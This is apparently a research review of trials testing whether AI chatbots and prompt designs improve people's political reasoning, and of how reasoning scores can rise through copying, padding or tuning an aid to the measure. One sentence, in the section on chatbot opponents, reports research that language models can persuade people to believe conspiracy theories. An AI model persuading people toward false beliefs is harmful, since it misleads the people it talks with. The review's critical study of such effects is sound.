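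### When to expect more reasons to help

Extra reasoning is most likely to help when a person's preference depends on facts she could have wrong and she looks for evidence against her view. Searching for such evidence produced the benefits in the death penalty and general knowledge experiments. New information can also help. *Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025), a study of the gun debate, concludes that facts can bring opponents' attitudes closer together, and the briefing in Singapore shifted some attitudes even though the questions did not.

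Giving reasons first is most likely to harm a choice when the person has little experience of the subject and what matters to her is hard to put into words. The resident may love the town centre for reasons she has never had to describe. If a chatbot asks her to explain her view, she may talk about shop takings because they are easy to talk about, and then give them more weight than she normally would. Extra material can also harm her choice when she can't tell what is relevant.

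If a person with a settled view uses an aid that only prompts them to explain why they hold it, their preference will probably stay the same. The most likely change is that they become more confident, which is an improvement only if they were right.

The question about cars involves all of these conditions. She could be wrong about the shops' trade, she knows her mother's needs better than any expert, and she may struggle to say what a quieter street would be worth to her. An aid could press her for evidence against her forecast about the shops while leaving her free to say that she would simply miss being able to drive in. If the aid pressed her equally hard on everything, her argument repertoire would rise by the same amount, but the experiments suggest that she could end up with a worse preference.

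## Experiments with AI reflection aids

A chatbot can respond to what someone has just written, which a fixed list of questions can't. It could question the resident about her forecast for the shops but not about her mother's needs. It could also supply ready-made reasons that improve her answer without affecting her view. Trials can help to distinguish these effects, but a lot depends on whether people still have the aid when they produce the text that researchers score.

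### A chatbot before a group discussion

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT scored what people said to each other after the chatbot sessions had ended. Participants read a short, neutral briefing on one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting local police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, spent seven minutes using the chatbot, doing a writing task or watching an unrelated video, and then rated their agreement again. They then discussed the policy by text message for ten minutes in groups of three, with no AI involved, and gave a final rating.

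All members of a group had spent the seven minutes in the same way. The researchers tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent in each group, and succeeded in 303 of the 391 groups. Opinion on public broadcasting was so lopsided that more than half of the groups discussing it had no opposing views. Of the 1,465 people recruited, 1,173 finished the study in a complete group, and losses were similar in all three arms.

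The chatbot ran on Gemma, an open model from Google, with detailed instructions. It was supposed to help people state their view and the main consideration behind it, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and understand how someone on the other side might reason. It was instructed to keep its replies to two or three sentences, not to persuade, praise or criticise, and not to keep asking for more reasons for the same position. If the resident used this chatbot, it might ask where drivers would go once the centre was closed, but it shouldn't ask for a third and fourth objection to the closure.

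People in the writing arm answered the same three questions alone. This is a much better comparison than the video because it holds both the time and the questions constant. But the chatbot could also present an opposing consideration directly, and it suggested a web search when someone asked for a fact and spent the last two minutes summing up the user's view. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they had looked for outside information. The trial can therefore show whether the chatbot as a whole works better than writing, but not which part of it matters.

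### The effect on the discussion

A language model scored each relevant message on seven dimensions adapted from the DQI and added up the scores. Each group's score was the average of its messages' totals. The table gives the differences between arms as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views | Groups without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
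| Chatbot and writing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing and video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Both of the chatbot's advantages across all groups remain statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot groups scored 0.23 points per message higher than the video groups, roughly what a group would gain if one message in four moved up one level on one dimension, such as from an incomplete reason to a complete one.

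The advantage over writing is less secure than the advantage over the video. When Li and colleagues weighted group members equally instead of weighting messages equally, the p-value for the comparison with writing rose from 0.026 to 0.054. The comparison with the video stayed significant.

The chatbot may well help like-minded groups as well as groups with opposing views. Its estimated effect in groups with opposing views was 0.27 points. Only 88 groups had no opposing views, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect in those groups runs from −0.27 to 0.32 points, which includes that estimate. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the gap between the two effects at 0.24 points, with a standard error of about 0.18. A larger effect where people disagreed would make sense, since they had opposing arguments to respond to, but the gap is too uncertain to confirm it.

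The trial also doesn't establish what improved. Compared with the video, respect for counterarguments rose by 0.08 points, level of justification by 0.06 and constructive politics by 0.05. Together these make up most of the 0.23, but none of them is significant alone. Across all seven dimensions and three comparisons, only one of 21 differences was significant, which is about what chance would produce. (It was in level of justification, where the chatbot groups beat the writing groups with a d of 0.27.)

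The result for counterarguments matters most to anyone who hopes a chatbot will make people take the other side seriously. Li and colleagues include it among the possible reasons for the overall improvement, but with a d of 0.20 and a p-value of 0.10, the data are also compatible with no change in counterarguments.

The chatbot seems to have helped weak contributors as well as strong ones. At each of the five points the researchers compared, from the lowest-scoring tenth of participants to the highest, scores were 0.17 to 0.39 points higher in the chatbot arm than in the video arm. Writing mainly raised the scores of people near the top. In the forecasting tournament, differences among the weakest rationales were the most informative about accuracy, so improving low scores may matter more than improving high ones.

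### Two opponents of facial recognition

Li and colleagues describe two participants who both strongly opposed live facial recognition at first, for similar reasons. One used the chatbot, which presented her with the argument that identifying suspects quickly might justify some loss of privacy. In the discussion, she acknowledged that the technology could help to catch criminals and find missing people, but said that an agency with access to it could use it for anything. Her messages averaged 7.40 points.

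The other participant wrote alone. In the group, she asked what would happen if the police misidentified her and described officers using cameras to stalk their wives. She gave no reasons for the other side, and her messages averaged 3.80.

Yet this participant knew those reasons, having written in a private reflection that the technology probably helped to find missing people and solve crimes. Both participants rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons at 5 out of 7, and both ended the study as strongly opposed as they had begun.

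The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the chatbot's benefits, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. It shows that a large gap in scores can come from what people choose to say, even when they know much the same arguments. Saying more of what they know still improves a group discussion, because the other members can respond only to what someone says. But the gap in scores is much weaker evidence that the first participant had a better-founded opinion.

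### Checks on the judge

Because Gemma was both the chatbot and the judge, Li and colleagues ran several checks on its scores. Group scores were almost identical across three separate runs of Gemma. They also scored every message again with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger Google model, and the two models' group scores correlated at 0.88. Finally, three people independently scored each of 108 messages. Both the people and Gemma judged 89 of these messages to be relevant. The table compares scores for single messages.

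| Dimension | Gemma and Gemini (r) | Gemma and people (r) | Exact match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.82 | 0.74 | 61% |
| Constructive politics | 0.77 | 0.63 | 52% |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.77 | 0.49 | 43% |
| Respect for groups | 0.32 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Total score | 0.77 | 0.70 | 15% |

The correlation of 0.70 for the total is respectable, and the judge did well on justification. On respect for counterarguments, Gemma's scores agreed much more closely with Gemini's than with those of the human raters. The two models may share a bias, since the same company makes both, but the human scores may have been noisy because the raters were members of the public, not trained coders.

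Gemma's scores for respect for groups had a correlation of 0.05 with the human raters' scores, so the two picked out different messages as especially respectful or disrespectful. Their scores still matched exactly on 73% of messages because most messages got the same middling score. The researchers name respect for groups as one source of the chatbot's benefit where members disagreed, but this is hard to accept when Gemma and the human raters don't agree on which messages show it.

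Scores could agree strongly overall and still be slightly too high for chatbot users. The most direct test would be to compare the three arms using only human scores, but 36 messages from each arm are far too few to detect a difference as small as 0.31 standard deviations.

### What happened to people's opinions

The chatbot had a clearer effect on when people changed their opinions than on how much they changed them. After the seven minutes, 30.1% of chatbot users had changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of people who wrote and 17.4% of people who watched the video. People in the video arm caught up during the discussion. From the first rating to the last, the average change was 0.73 points in the chatbot arm, 0.76 in the writing arm and 0.79 in the video arm.

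About one in six people changed their rating after watching a video about something else, so some of the changes in every arm probably come from people using the seven-point scale inconsistently. This noise would make a real difference between the arms harder to detect.

Li and colleagues see the equal totals, and the shift of opinions in the same direction in every arm, as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer people. That's reasonable for average opinion. They also suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits of a discussion in advance. In line with this, chatbot users initially reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people in either of the other arms did (d = 0.16 and 0.17), but these gaps shrank and were no longer significant after everyone had talked.

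Equal change doesn't mean the resulting preferences were equally good. Suppose the resident and a neighbour both become one point more favourable to closing the town centre. The resident may have learned that most shoppers come by bus, while the neighbour may have given in to two people who disagreed with him. The trial had no outcome that could distinguish between these changes. The surveys measured how certain, prepared and well informed people felt, but not what they knew about the policy, whether their position fitted their values, or whether they still held it a month later.

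The groups' membership may have mattered more than the aid. In groups without opposing views, people's average extremity rose during the discussion from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 3. In groups with opposing views, it barely changed (1.92 to 1.96). The increase in like-minded groups was somewhat smaller after the chatbot than in the other arms, but not significantly.

Another result shows how the DQI can miss good thinking. The researchers found admissions of ignorance in 41.7% of the written reflections and 21.5% of the chatbot conversations. People who admitted a gap in their knowledge later scored slightly lower on level of justification. Someone who has noticed that she doesn't know how a policy works may be reluctant to claim much for it, but such restraint earns no credit on the DQI. A resident who told her group "I don't know whether the shops would lose trade" would score lower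 than one who said confidently that they would lose trade and explained why that was bad.

### Prompts on the screen while people write

Earlier trials scored text that people wrote with the aid still available. Yeo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Help Me Reflect*, divided 120 people recruited online among four versions of a discussion page. All of them wrote a post on whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. Three of the versions had a button that showed prompts written by GPT-3.5, a model that is now long out of date:

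- Persona prompts described fictional people with different views on the issue, giving each one's name, age and occupation.
- Story prompts presented such views in a short narrative.
- Temporal prompts asked about the writer's own past experience.

Two coders scored the posts on five measures, including argument repertoire, which was scored as a single total for both sides. The coders agreed well, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.86. The researchers removed three outliers, leaving 117 posts.

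| Measure | No prompts | Persona | Story | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 2.72 | 3.60 | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| Themes | 2.55 | 3.77 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Stated an opinion | 48% | 93% | 68% | 73% |
| Justification (0 to 3) | 2.34 | 2.67 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Covered both sides | 24% | 70% | 54% | 30% |

Persona prompts did best. Posts written with them covered significantly more themes than posts written without prompts, and were more likely to state an opinion and to cover both sides. Temporal prompts significantly increased only the number of themes, and story prompts significantly increased only the share of posts covering both sides. No type of prompt significantly improved justification compared with no prompts, although posts written with persona prompts were better justified than those written with temporal prompts.

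The differences in argument repertoire narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). With about 30 people per group, this is only weak evidence that the prompts had no effect. The persona group outscored the group without prompts by a d of about 0.6, which would be a substantial effect if a larger trial confirmed it.

The persona and temporal groups had similar totals, at 3.60 and 3.40, but 70% of persona posts covered both sides, compared with 30% of temporal posts. People who thought about their own past had more to say, but mostly in favour of what they already believed.

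The persona prompts contained other people's views, so a writer could cover both sides by paraphrasing two of them. One participant praised the prompts for showing views on both sides and said they could change her mind, which suggests she did more than copy. But someone who paraphrased without thinking could have scored the same, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to write again without the button.

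### The same prompts as images, video and audio

*Enhancing Deliberativeness* (Yeo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the format of a prompt matters. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to eight groups of 25, one for each combination of prompt type (persona or story) and format (text, images with text, video or audio). GPT-4 wrote the content, which was the same in every format. Participants then wrote a post on whether human activity is mainly responsible for climate change, and two coders scored it on the same five measures.

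| Measure | Persona prompts | Story prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | **Video 3.60; other formats 2.32 to 2.60** | 2.60 to 2.88 |
| Themes | 4.08 to 5.48 | **Video 5.52; image 3.72** |
| Stated an opinion | 60% to 84% | **Text 48%; other formats 76% to 84%** |
| Justification (0 to 3) | 1.92 to 2.20 | **Video 2.32; image 1.44** |
| Covered both sides | 20% to 48% | 16% to 44% |

Video did best overall, and with persona prompts it produced at least one more argument per post than any other format. But in a separate study of ten students, text ranked highest for persona prompts, so popularity with users is a poor guide to which version of an aid will raise scores.

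The trial had no group without an aid, so it shows which formats did better than others but not whether any of them helped. A comparison with the earlier trial is discouraging but far from conclusive, because the topic, model and participants all changed. In 2024, participants using text personas gave 3.60 arguments per post, and 70% of their posts covered both sides. In 2025 the figures were 2.32 and 28%, and even the 2024 participants without prompts gave more than 2.32 arguments. The difference mostly shows that raw scores are hard to interpret without a comparison group writing on the same question.

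The topic is also a poor fit for the measure of balance, which Yeo and colleagues call constructiveness, as vaccines and autism would be. The evidence that human activity is the main cause of recent climate change is overwhelming, yet a well-informed writer who firmly took that position would score 0, while one who gave equal space to sunspots as a cause would score 1.

### Arguing with a chatbot

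Some aids give people an opponent to argue with. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 American Republicans and Democrats argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting. In half of the experimental conditions, people were assigned to argue for their own view, and in the other half against it. The chatbot always took the opposite side. Another 58 people wrote an essay for or against their own view without AI.

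In this design, the side people argue determines which reasons they write and which they read. A supporter of postal voting who argues for it writes own-side reasons and reads the chatbot's reasons against it. If she has to argue against it, she writes other-side reasons and reads the chatbot's articulate defence of her own view.

People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side on the issue than people who argued against themselves (d = 0.20). Their preference for people who agreed with them over people who didn't also fell more (d = 0.21). The researchers had expected the opposite. People who defended their own view also moved further on the issue than people who wrote an essay defending theirs (d = 0.43).

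Zhu and colleagues didn't code the quality of participants' reasoning. If they had counted other-side reasons, people told to argue against themselves would probably have scored much higher, since that was their task. Yet their opinions moved less, so in this setting, reading good opposing arguments seems to have affected people more than writing their own did. A coder who saw only what people wrote would have expected the opposite.

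Several features of the trial complicate this conclusion. Of the people told to argue against their own view, 17.3% didn't, which probably made the task look less effective than it could be. Few participants wrote essays, and those who defended their own view saw no opposing arguments. A printed list of counterarguments might have shifted views as much as the chatbot did. Moving towards the other side also isn't necessarily an improvement, because the chatbot argued against people's views whether or not they were right.

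Compared with the matching essay task, defending their own view in a dialogue made people report much better understanding of the other side's perspective at the time (d = 0.74) but reduced their support for democratic norms (d = 0.35). Nearly half of the participants started with the highest possible score for this support, so scores had more room to fall than to rise.

People who argued against themselves reported less understanding of the other side than the matching essay writers did (d = 0.53). The chatbot's defence of their real view may have discouraged them from reconsidering it. However, their general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose slightly between the first session and a second one two weeks later. This result comes from an unplanned analysis, and about a third of the participants didn't return, so it needs confirming in a new trial.

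When people argued against their own view, a chatbot that looked for common ground reduced hostility more than one that tried to win (d = 0.26). Offering a £1 bonus for a persuasive performance didn't reduce hostility, but in the more combative conversations, people who had the offer rated their own critical reflection much higher (d = 0.70). They may have thought harder or felt that they ought to have, which is a reason to be cautious about any trial that relies on such ratings.

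A chatbot that argues for a position can lead people towards the truth or away from it. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas Costello and others in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello's team reporting that language models can persuade people to believe in them. An aid's ability to change minds is therefore weak evidence that it can improve preferences.

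### What each trial tested

The table also includes the 2025 trial of a bot that joined online discussions to add missing arguments.

| Aid | Comparison | What researchers coded | Aid present while people wrote? | Result | Test of the preference itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning chatbot, Li and colleagues | Writing; unrelated video | DQI scores for a later discussion | No | d = 0.27; d = 0.31 | None; similar opinion change in all arms |
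| Written prompts, Yeo and colleagues, 2024 | No prompts | Five measures, including argument repertoire | Yes | No significant effect on number of arguments; personas increased two-sided posts | None |
| Prompts in four formats, Yeo and colleagues, 2025 | Other formats | The same five measures | Yes | More arguments with persona videos | None |
| Chatbot opponent, Zhu and colleagues | Essay; other versions of the chatbot | No reasoning measure | Yes | More opinion change after defending one's own view | None; opinion change only |
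| Bot adding missing arguments, 2025 | No bot | Distinct arguments | Yes | About 10% more | Perceived openness to other views did not change significantly |

Li and colleagues removed the aid before scoring, but this addresses only part of the problem. Their participants entered the discussion soon after the chatbot summarized their views, so they could have repeated the summary from memory. A discussion held a week later, or on a policy the chatbot had never mentioned, would better test whether people had learned to reason differently.

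None of the trials in the first four rows measured integrative complexity, so they can't show whether an aid would move the resident from listing considerations, as in answer B, to weighing them, as in answer C. The closest measure is the DQI's category for constructive politics, which gives higher scores for compromise. Scores in that category rose in the chatbot groups, but not significantly.

These four trials also all concern public questions, where one person's opinion rarely decides what happens to her. An aid for personal decisions would be easier to evaluate. If people used a chatbot to choose between two jobs or two courses, researchers could ask them a few weeks later whether they were happy with their choice, as Wilson and colleagues did with the women who took home posters.

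## How the scores can rise without better reasoning

In most of these trials, people wrote with the aid still on the screen. A higher score could therefore come from the page layout, the audience they had in mind, or reasons the aid had just given them. Designers can add to the problem by tuning an aid until the score goes up.

The clearest failure is surface compliance, where someone produces what coders count without doing the reasoning it is meant to show. But scores can also rise without any faking. If a resident writes down an argument she has known for years because a form has a space for it, her score can rise even though her reasoning hasn't improved.

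### Bars, boxes and minutes

Small changes to a web page can raise argument repertoire. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* describes an experiment in which 80 people in Singapore, nearly all undergraduates, replied to a post about immigration. Some saw a bar that filled as they typed and was full at 400 words. Some wrote their position, explanation and evidence in three separate boxes, while others had a single box whose title asked for all three.

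People who saw the bar gave an average of 6.50 arguments, and those who didn't gave 5.05. The averages were 6.40 with three boxes and 5.15 with one. But these averages don't show how much the effect of each feature depended on the other.

| | No bar | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 4.90 | 5.20 |
| Three boxes | 5.10 | 7.80 |

Either feature alone added at most 0.3 arguments, while the two together added 2.9. Each average in the table comes from only 20 people, so the true effects could be quite different.

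The paper also contradicts itself about the boxes. According to its results section, they significantly increased the number of arguments, but according to its discussion, they significantly affected only the length of replies. The averages in the table fit the results section, so the discussion is probably wrong.

The bar's overall effect was a d of about 0.87, far above the 0.31 that Li and colleagues found for their chatbot. Repertoire can therefore increase considerably without any help with thinking. The comparison doesn't show that a bar works better than a chatbot, because the two trials used different measures and small samples often produce exaggerated effects.

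The time people have to answer also matters. In the first study in *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024), 100 people recruited online gave their opinion of a four-day working week. They had between one and five minutes, including time to read and type. The page hid the submit button until the last ten seconds and sent the answer automatically when time ran out.

| Minutes | Words | Arguments | Arguments per 100 words |
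|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 1.85 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 2.40 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 71.0 | 3.30 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 3.39 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 3.35 | 4.4 |

The number of arguments people gave rose with the time allowed up to about three minutes, then levelled off. People who had written on the same question without a time limit took 3.07 minutes on average, so many of those given one or two minutes probably ran out of time. The paper recommends four minutes, but the differences between three, four and five minutes were not significant.

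A second study tested four ways of getting people to spend longer on their answers, such as a message suggesting that they review what they had written. The number of arguments didn't differ significantly between the four groups. Every group received one of these interventions, so the study can't show whether they worked better than no intervention.

### Asking for reasons against

Researchers can also request counterarguments directly on the form. Scholl, Pingree and colleagues (2016), in *Here's What You'll Learn From This News Story*, asked 281 students to list reasons for and against embryonic stem cell research in two labelled columns of boxes. The students averaged 2.49 reasons for their own side and 2.00 for the other. Their lists were much more balanced than those of Perkins's students, who had no such columns.

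The labelled columns probably explain much of the better balance, but the studies also differed in how they counted. Scholl and colleagues counted every box a student had filled in without checking that it contained a reason, so "I can't think of any" would have earned a point. A score can easily rise this way without any reasoning, which coders would prevent by reading the answers.

General encouragement to think may have no effect. In *Nudge for Deliberativeness*, Edith Manosevitch put cues in news articles, such as a statement that thinking about issues is important, and found no significant effect on argument repertoire. Lord and colleagues had a similar result when they told people to be fair about the death penalty. People seem to respond more to a specific task than to advice about their attitude.

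In *Promoting online deliberation quality*, Manosevitch, Steinfeld and Lev-On propose a different cue, a banner that leads people to see an online forum as a place for public deliberation. The banner would show people what kind of contribution others expect. If it worked, researchers would still need to find out whether people had thought more or only adjusted their style to suit the forum.

### Remembering more is not the same as padding

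None of these page designs supplied an argument, so the Singapore participants must have already known the arguments they wrote, picked them up from the post they were answering, or worked them out on the spot. The coders ignored repetitions, and the bar did not significantly lengthen replies, so padding is unlikely to explain the bar's effect.

Such gains look legitimate under one view of argument repertoire. Scholl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on coverage of a presidential debate, in which researchers concluded that the measure reflects the reasons people hold in long-term memory, not whichever ones are on their minds at the time. If so, a page that draws out more of those reasons gives a more accurate score, and the score without the bar was too low.

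This is a reason to accept the score, but not to conclude that the aid improved anyone's reasoning. A pupil who gets ten extra minutes in an exam may write a better answer, and that answer may reflect what she knows more fairly, but she hasn't learned more history. The gain Perkins got by asking for both sides had the same limitation.

A gain in recall can still be useful. If a box reminds the resident of the air quality when she is about to vote on the closure, she may vote with more of what she knows in mind, though the benefit is limited to that occasion.

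### Writing for an audience

People also write differently when they expect to defend their views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Participants wrote their thoughts either before or after rating their attitudes. Some expected nobody to question them. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown.

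The table shows the average integrative complexity of what they wrote.

| Expected audience | Thoughts first | Attitudes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting an audience of unknown views raised complexity scores by about half a point among people who hadn't yet committed to a position and lowered them by a quarter of a point among those who had. Tetlock and colleagues explain that uncommitted people try to anticipate objections from any direction, while committed people look for ways to justify what they have already said.

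The increase could come from impression management, the attempt to control how others see us. Someone who doesn't know what her listener thinks can protect herself by granting that both sides have a point. But the increase could also reflect a real change in thinking, because expecting questions gives her a reason to look for weaknesses in her view.

Some of the evidence favours real change. The researchers had told participants their written thoughts were confidential, so they had little reason to polish them for the audience. People also shifted their attitudes towards those of a liberal or conservative listener only when they had written their thoughts first, as if they had used the time to consider how the listener saw the issue.

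Other evidence suggests that people cared how they looked to the audience. Among people facing an audience of unknown views, the more socially anxious ones wrote more complex thoughts. When the researchers controlled for the thoughts people had listed, the attitude shifts became smaller but didn't disappear. Even confidential notes can be a rehearsal for a conversation. Tetlock and colleagues see the two explanations as complementary, which seems right, since preparing to look reasonable may require some actual reasoning.

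The effect may not extend to every task. In the thesis *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and accountability didn't produce the predicted increases in cognitive complexity or in one kind of accuracy. There may be fewer objections to anticipate when judging one person's performance than when judging a political controversy.

The same problem arises on a larger scale with politicians. The title of Tetlock's 1981 paper on shifts in presidents' rhetoric after elections asks whether they reflect "impression management or cognitive adjustment". A candidate may simplify the issues to win votes and stop when the campaign ends. Or a new president may speak in more complex terms because the job has exposed him to problems he hadn't understood as a candidate.

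The timing of changes can help separate these explanations. If complexity depended mainly on what presidents had learned, it should rise as they gained experience. But in the human-coded scores that Conway and colleagues tried to reproduce, it fell over the first term. That fits presidents simplifying their speeches as they prepare to campaign again, though they might also do so because they have made up their minds about most policies.

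In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move their opinions towards those of an audience and return to their earlier views once it has gone.

The obvious risk in trials of reflection aids is that a chatbot acts as an audience. People who type their views to something that replies may take more care than people who write on a blank page. If the chatbot seems to favour the closure, the resident may move towards it for the same reason she would with a person. Researchers can reduce this difference between the groups by telling the comparison group that someone will read and respond to their answers.

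The order of questions also matters, because measuring argument repertoire starts with asking for a position. In the experiment, stating a position had little effect on people who expected no audience (1.64 compared with 1.56), so an anonymous survey can probably ask for a position first without lowering complexity. If people expect to defend their position, asking for it first could make them reason more simply.

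### Reasons that came from the aid

A chatbot can also raise the score by supplying reasons. If the resident copied the reasons "cleaner air" and "safer streets" from a chatbot, her score would double between answers A and B even if she gave neither reason any weight.

The most direct evidence on this is the overlap between the 2026 essays about a $19 million offer and the chatbot's responses. The problem is worse if people let the chatbot write for them. The resident could paste in a balanced paragraph she had barely read, and coders would then be scoring the chatbot's writing.

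Researchers had similar difficulties long before chatbots, because news articles and briefings also supply reasons. In *News quality and public opinion*, 557 people read an article about a local dispute over storing carbon dioxide underground. The researchers varied how well the article substantiated its arguments and how constructively the parties seemed to be working together. They measured the quality of public opinion by argument repertoire and concluded that better journalism would improve it. But shortly after reading an article, a person can list its reasons without having weighed them.

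In *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, Maier and Bächtiger (2024) ran an experiment with almost 300 Germans on political rights for foreigners. Participants who did a short online exercise that asked them to respond to arguments on both sides then had higher argument repertoire and integrative complexity than those who didn't, including those who had only received information. Maier and Bächtiger take the higher scores as a sign of well-considered opinions.

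The comparison with people who only received information suggests that responding to arguments does more than reading. But the exercise also gave people practice in discussing the points that would earn them credit. People who were already negative about foreigners' rights became more sceptical. They may have understood their reasons better, or they may have practised defending their view, and either could explain higher scores.

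People don't necessarily absorb the reasons they're given for each side equally. Scholl and colleagues had students read a short quotation that presented the stem cell debate as a matter of either ethics or political tactics. Some then watched a three-minute news report on the science. Those who read the ethics quotation and watched the report gave about 20% more reasons for their own side than the other groups, but not significantly more for the other side.

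The researchers worry that such effects could build up into a harmful imbalance. A simpler explanation is that most of the students already supported the research, and the report covered its medical applications, which are reasons in favour of it. The students may have learned own-side reasons because the report contained few others. Researchers should check which reasons an aid supplied before concluding that it makes people one-sided.

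The ethics quotation contained a reason for each side, since it mentioned both protecting embryos and finding cures. If students had copied these reasons, their counts should have risen even without the report, but the counts didn't rise. So people don't automatically repeat everything they have just read.

Borrowing a reason is fine if the resident understands it and can use it later. Most of what anyone knows about politics comes from others, and few people have worked out for themselves that fewer cars mean cleaner air. Scholl and colleagues mention a reanalysis of the Electronic Dialogue discussions in which hearing other people's reasons increased repertoire only through people expressing reasons themselves. The result is correlational, but it suggests that someone who lets a chatbot write her answer may miss the benefit of expressing reasons herself.

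### Tuning an aid to the score

A designer can produce surface compliance without intending to. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a chatbot on 50 people each and keeps the version with the highest average repertoire. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two reasons, each average has a standard error of 2/√50, or about 0.28. Even if all 20 versions are equally good, the highest average will typically be about 0.5 reasons too high by luck. The team can correct this by testing the chosen version on new people.

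Testing on new people won't solve the problem if the winning version does raise the score, but for the wrong reason. One version might ask how a closure would affect shoppers, then traders, then delivery drivers, so that one worry about access is counted as three reasons. Another might end every conversation by asking for a compromise, which would raise the integrative complexity score whether or not a compromise made sense.

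Let R be how much a version improves reasoning and F how much it raises the score in other ways. If R and F vary independently across versions and follow bell curves, then a version that scores s points above average is expected to have an R that is above average by

s × σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_F²),

where σ_R and σ_F are the standard deviations of R and F. Suppose σ_R is 0.2 reasons and σ_F is 0.6, because it is easier to change how people write than how they think. A version that scores one full reason above average would then have improved reasoning by only 0.04/0.40, or 0.1 reasons, more than the average version. The other 0.9 would come from prompting people to produce what coders count.

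Automatic training on the score would apply the same pressure over many more versions, without anyone having to think of the tricks in advance. We don't know how large this effect is in practice, because the chatbots in the trials described above followed written instructions, and none of the trials compared an aid before and after such training. Li and colleagues did rule out one trick by telling their chatbot not to keep asking for more reasons on the same side.

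Tuning on one measure and testing on another can catch the problem only if the measures fail in different ways. In the accountability experiment, integrative complexity correlated at −0.80 with how one-sided people's thoughts were, so the two measures shared 64% of their variation. A chatbot that got people to add a sentence for the other side would probably raise both argument repertoire and integrative complexity, so agreement between them would be little evidence of better reasoning.

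### Checks that separate the explanations

Researchers can test for most of these problems, though each test has its own weakness.

A comparison group should spend the same amount of time answering the same questions without AI. This shows how much of the gain comes from being asked the questions, which comparing scores before and after can't show on its own. As in the trial by Li and colleagues, this design won't show which part of the chatbot's help matters.

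In a delayed test, people write again some weeks later, without the aid and without being asked for opposing reasons. Copied phrases and elastic-band shifts should mostly have faded by then. If people take the test at home, researchers also need to prevent or detect the use of other chatbots, for example by recording whether text was typed or pasted.

If people also write on a new topic, they can't reuse what the chatbot told them about the old one. A gain on the new topic suggests a change in how they approach issues in general. But a null result doesn't mean the chatbot failed, since someone can learn a lot about traffic without reasoning better about schools. One trial in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of planned experiments in economics, includes plans to test people on both the original topic and a new one. The plan is to recruit 1,500 people at first, and 4,000 to measure medium-term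 effects and try the second topic. The measures include a score for how thoughtful people's arguments are.

Coders can also compare each answer with the chatbot's transcript and leave out reasons that the chatbot mentioned first. This is a strict test, because the resident may have been about to mention clean air herself. The true figure should usually lie between the counts with and without those reasons.

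Length is harder to deal with, because it takes words to state a reason. In the study of reflection time, words and arguments rose together. If researchers adjust statistically for length, they may remove a real gain along with the padding. Giving everyone the same word limit is better. If people have already written their answers, coders can score the same number of words from each, though this penalises people who leave opposing arguments until last.

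Coders shouldn't know who used the aid or which answers came first. Phrases that chatbots often use may reveal this, so researchers can ask coders to guess each writer's group. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

Finally, researchers can ask people which of their reasons would change their choice if it turned out to be false. Someone who copied a reason without giving it any weight should say that losing it would make no difference. Researchers should ask how far a rating would move rather than whether the choice would change, because the resident might have two reasons that are each enough to make her oppose the closure, and she would still oppose it without either one. If she gave weight to a reason for the other side, she should oppose the closure more strongly without it.

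People may answer this question badly, as the women who explained their taste in posters might have, but it is still a useful check on reasons that people don't even claim to care about.

### One trial, worked through

Here is how the checks could fit together in a single trial. All the numbers are invented.

A town recruits 1,200 residents. Everyone first writes an answer about closing the centre to cars, and most answers resemble answer A. Half then spend ten minutes with a chatbot. The other half spend ten minutes answering the same opening questions in writing, expecting a researcher to read and reply. Everyone answers again straight away, and 400 people from each group return two weeks later to answer once more without help. For simplicity, the figures below cover only those 800.

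Immediately after the session, a typical chatbot user has moved from answer A to answer B, and the average gain is 2.0 reasons. A trial without any checks would end with this measurement. Each row of the table adds a check to those in the rows above it.

| Check added | Gain with chatbot | Gain with questions only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions without AI | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Blind coding | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
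| First 60 words of each answer only | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Two weeks later, without help | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Leaving out reasons the chatbot supplied | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Counting only reasons that would move the person's rating if false | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The gain of 2.0 reasons has shrunk to an advantage of 0.4. The largest drop comes from the comparison group, which achieved nearly half of the original gain with a list of questions. Waiting two weeks and excluding the reasons the chatbot supplied each reduce the gain by another 0.2.

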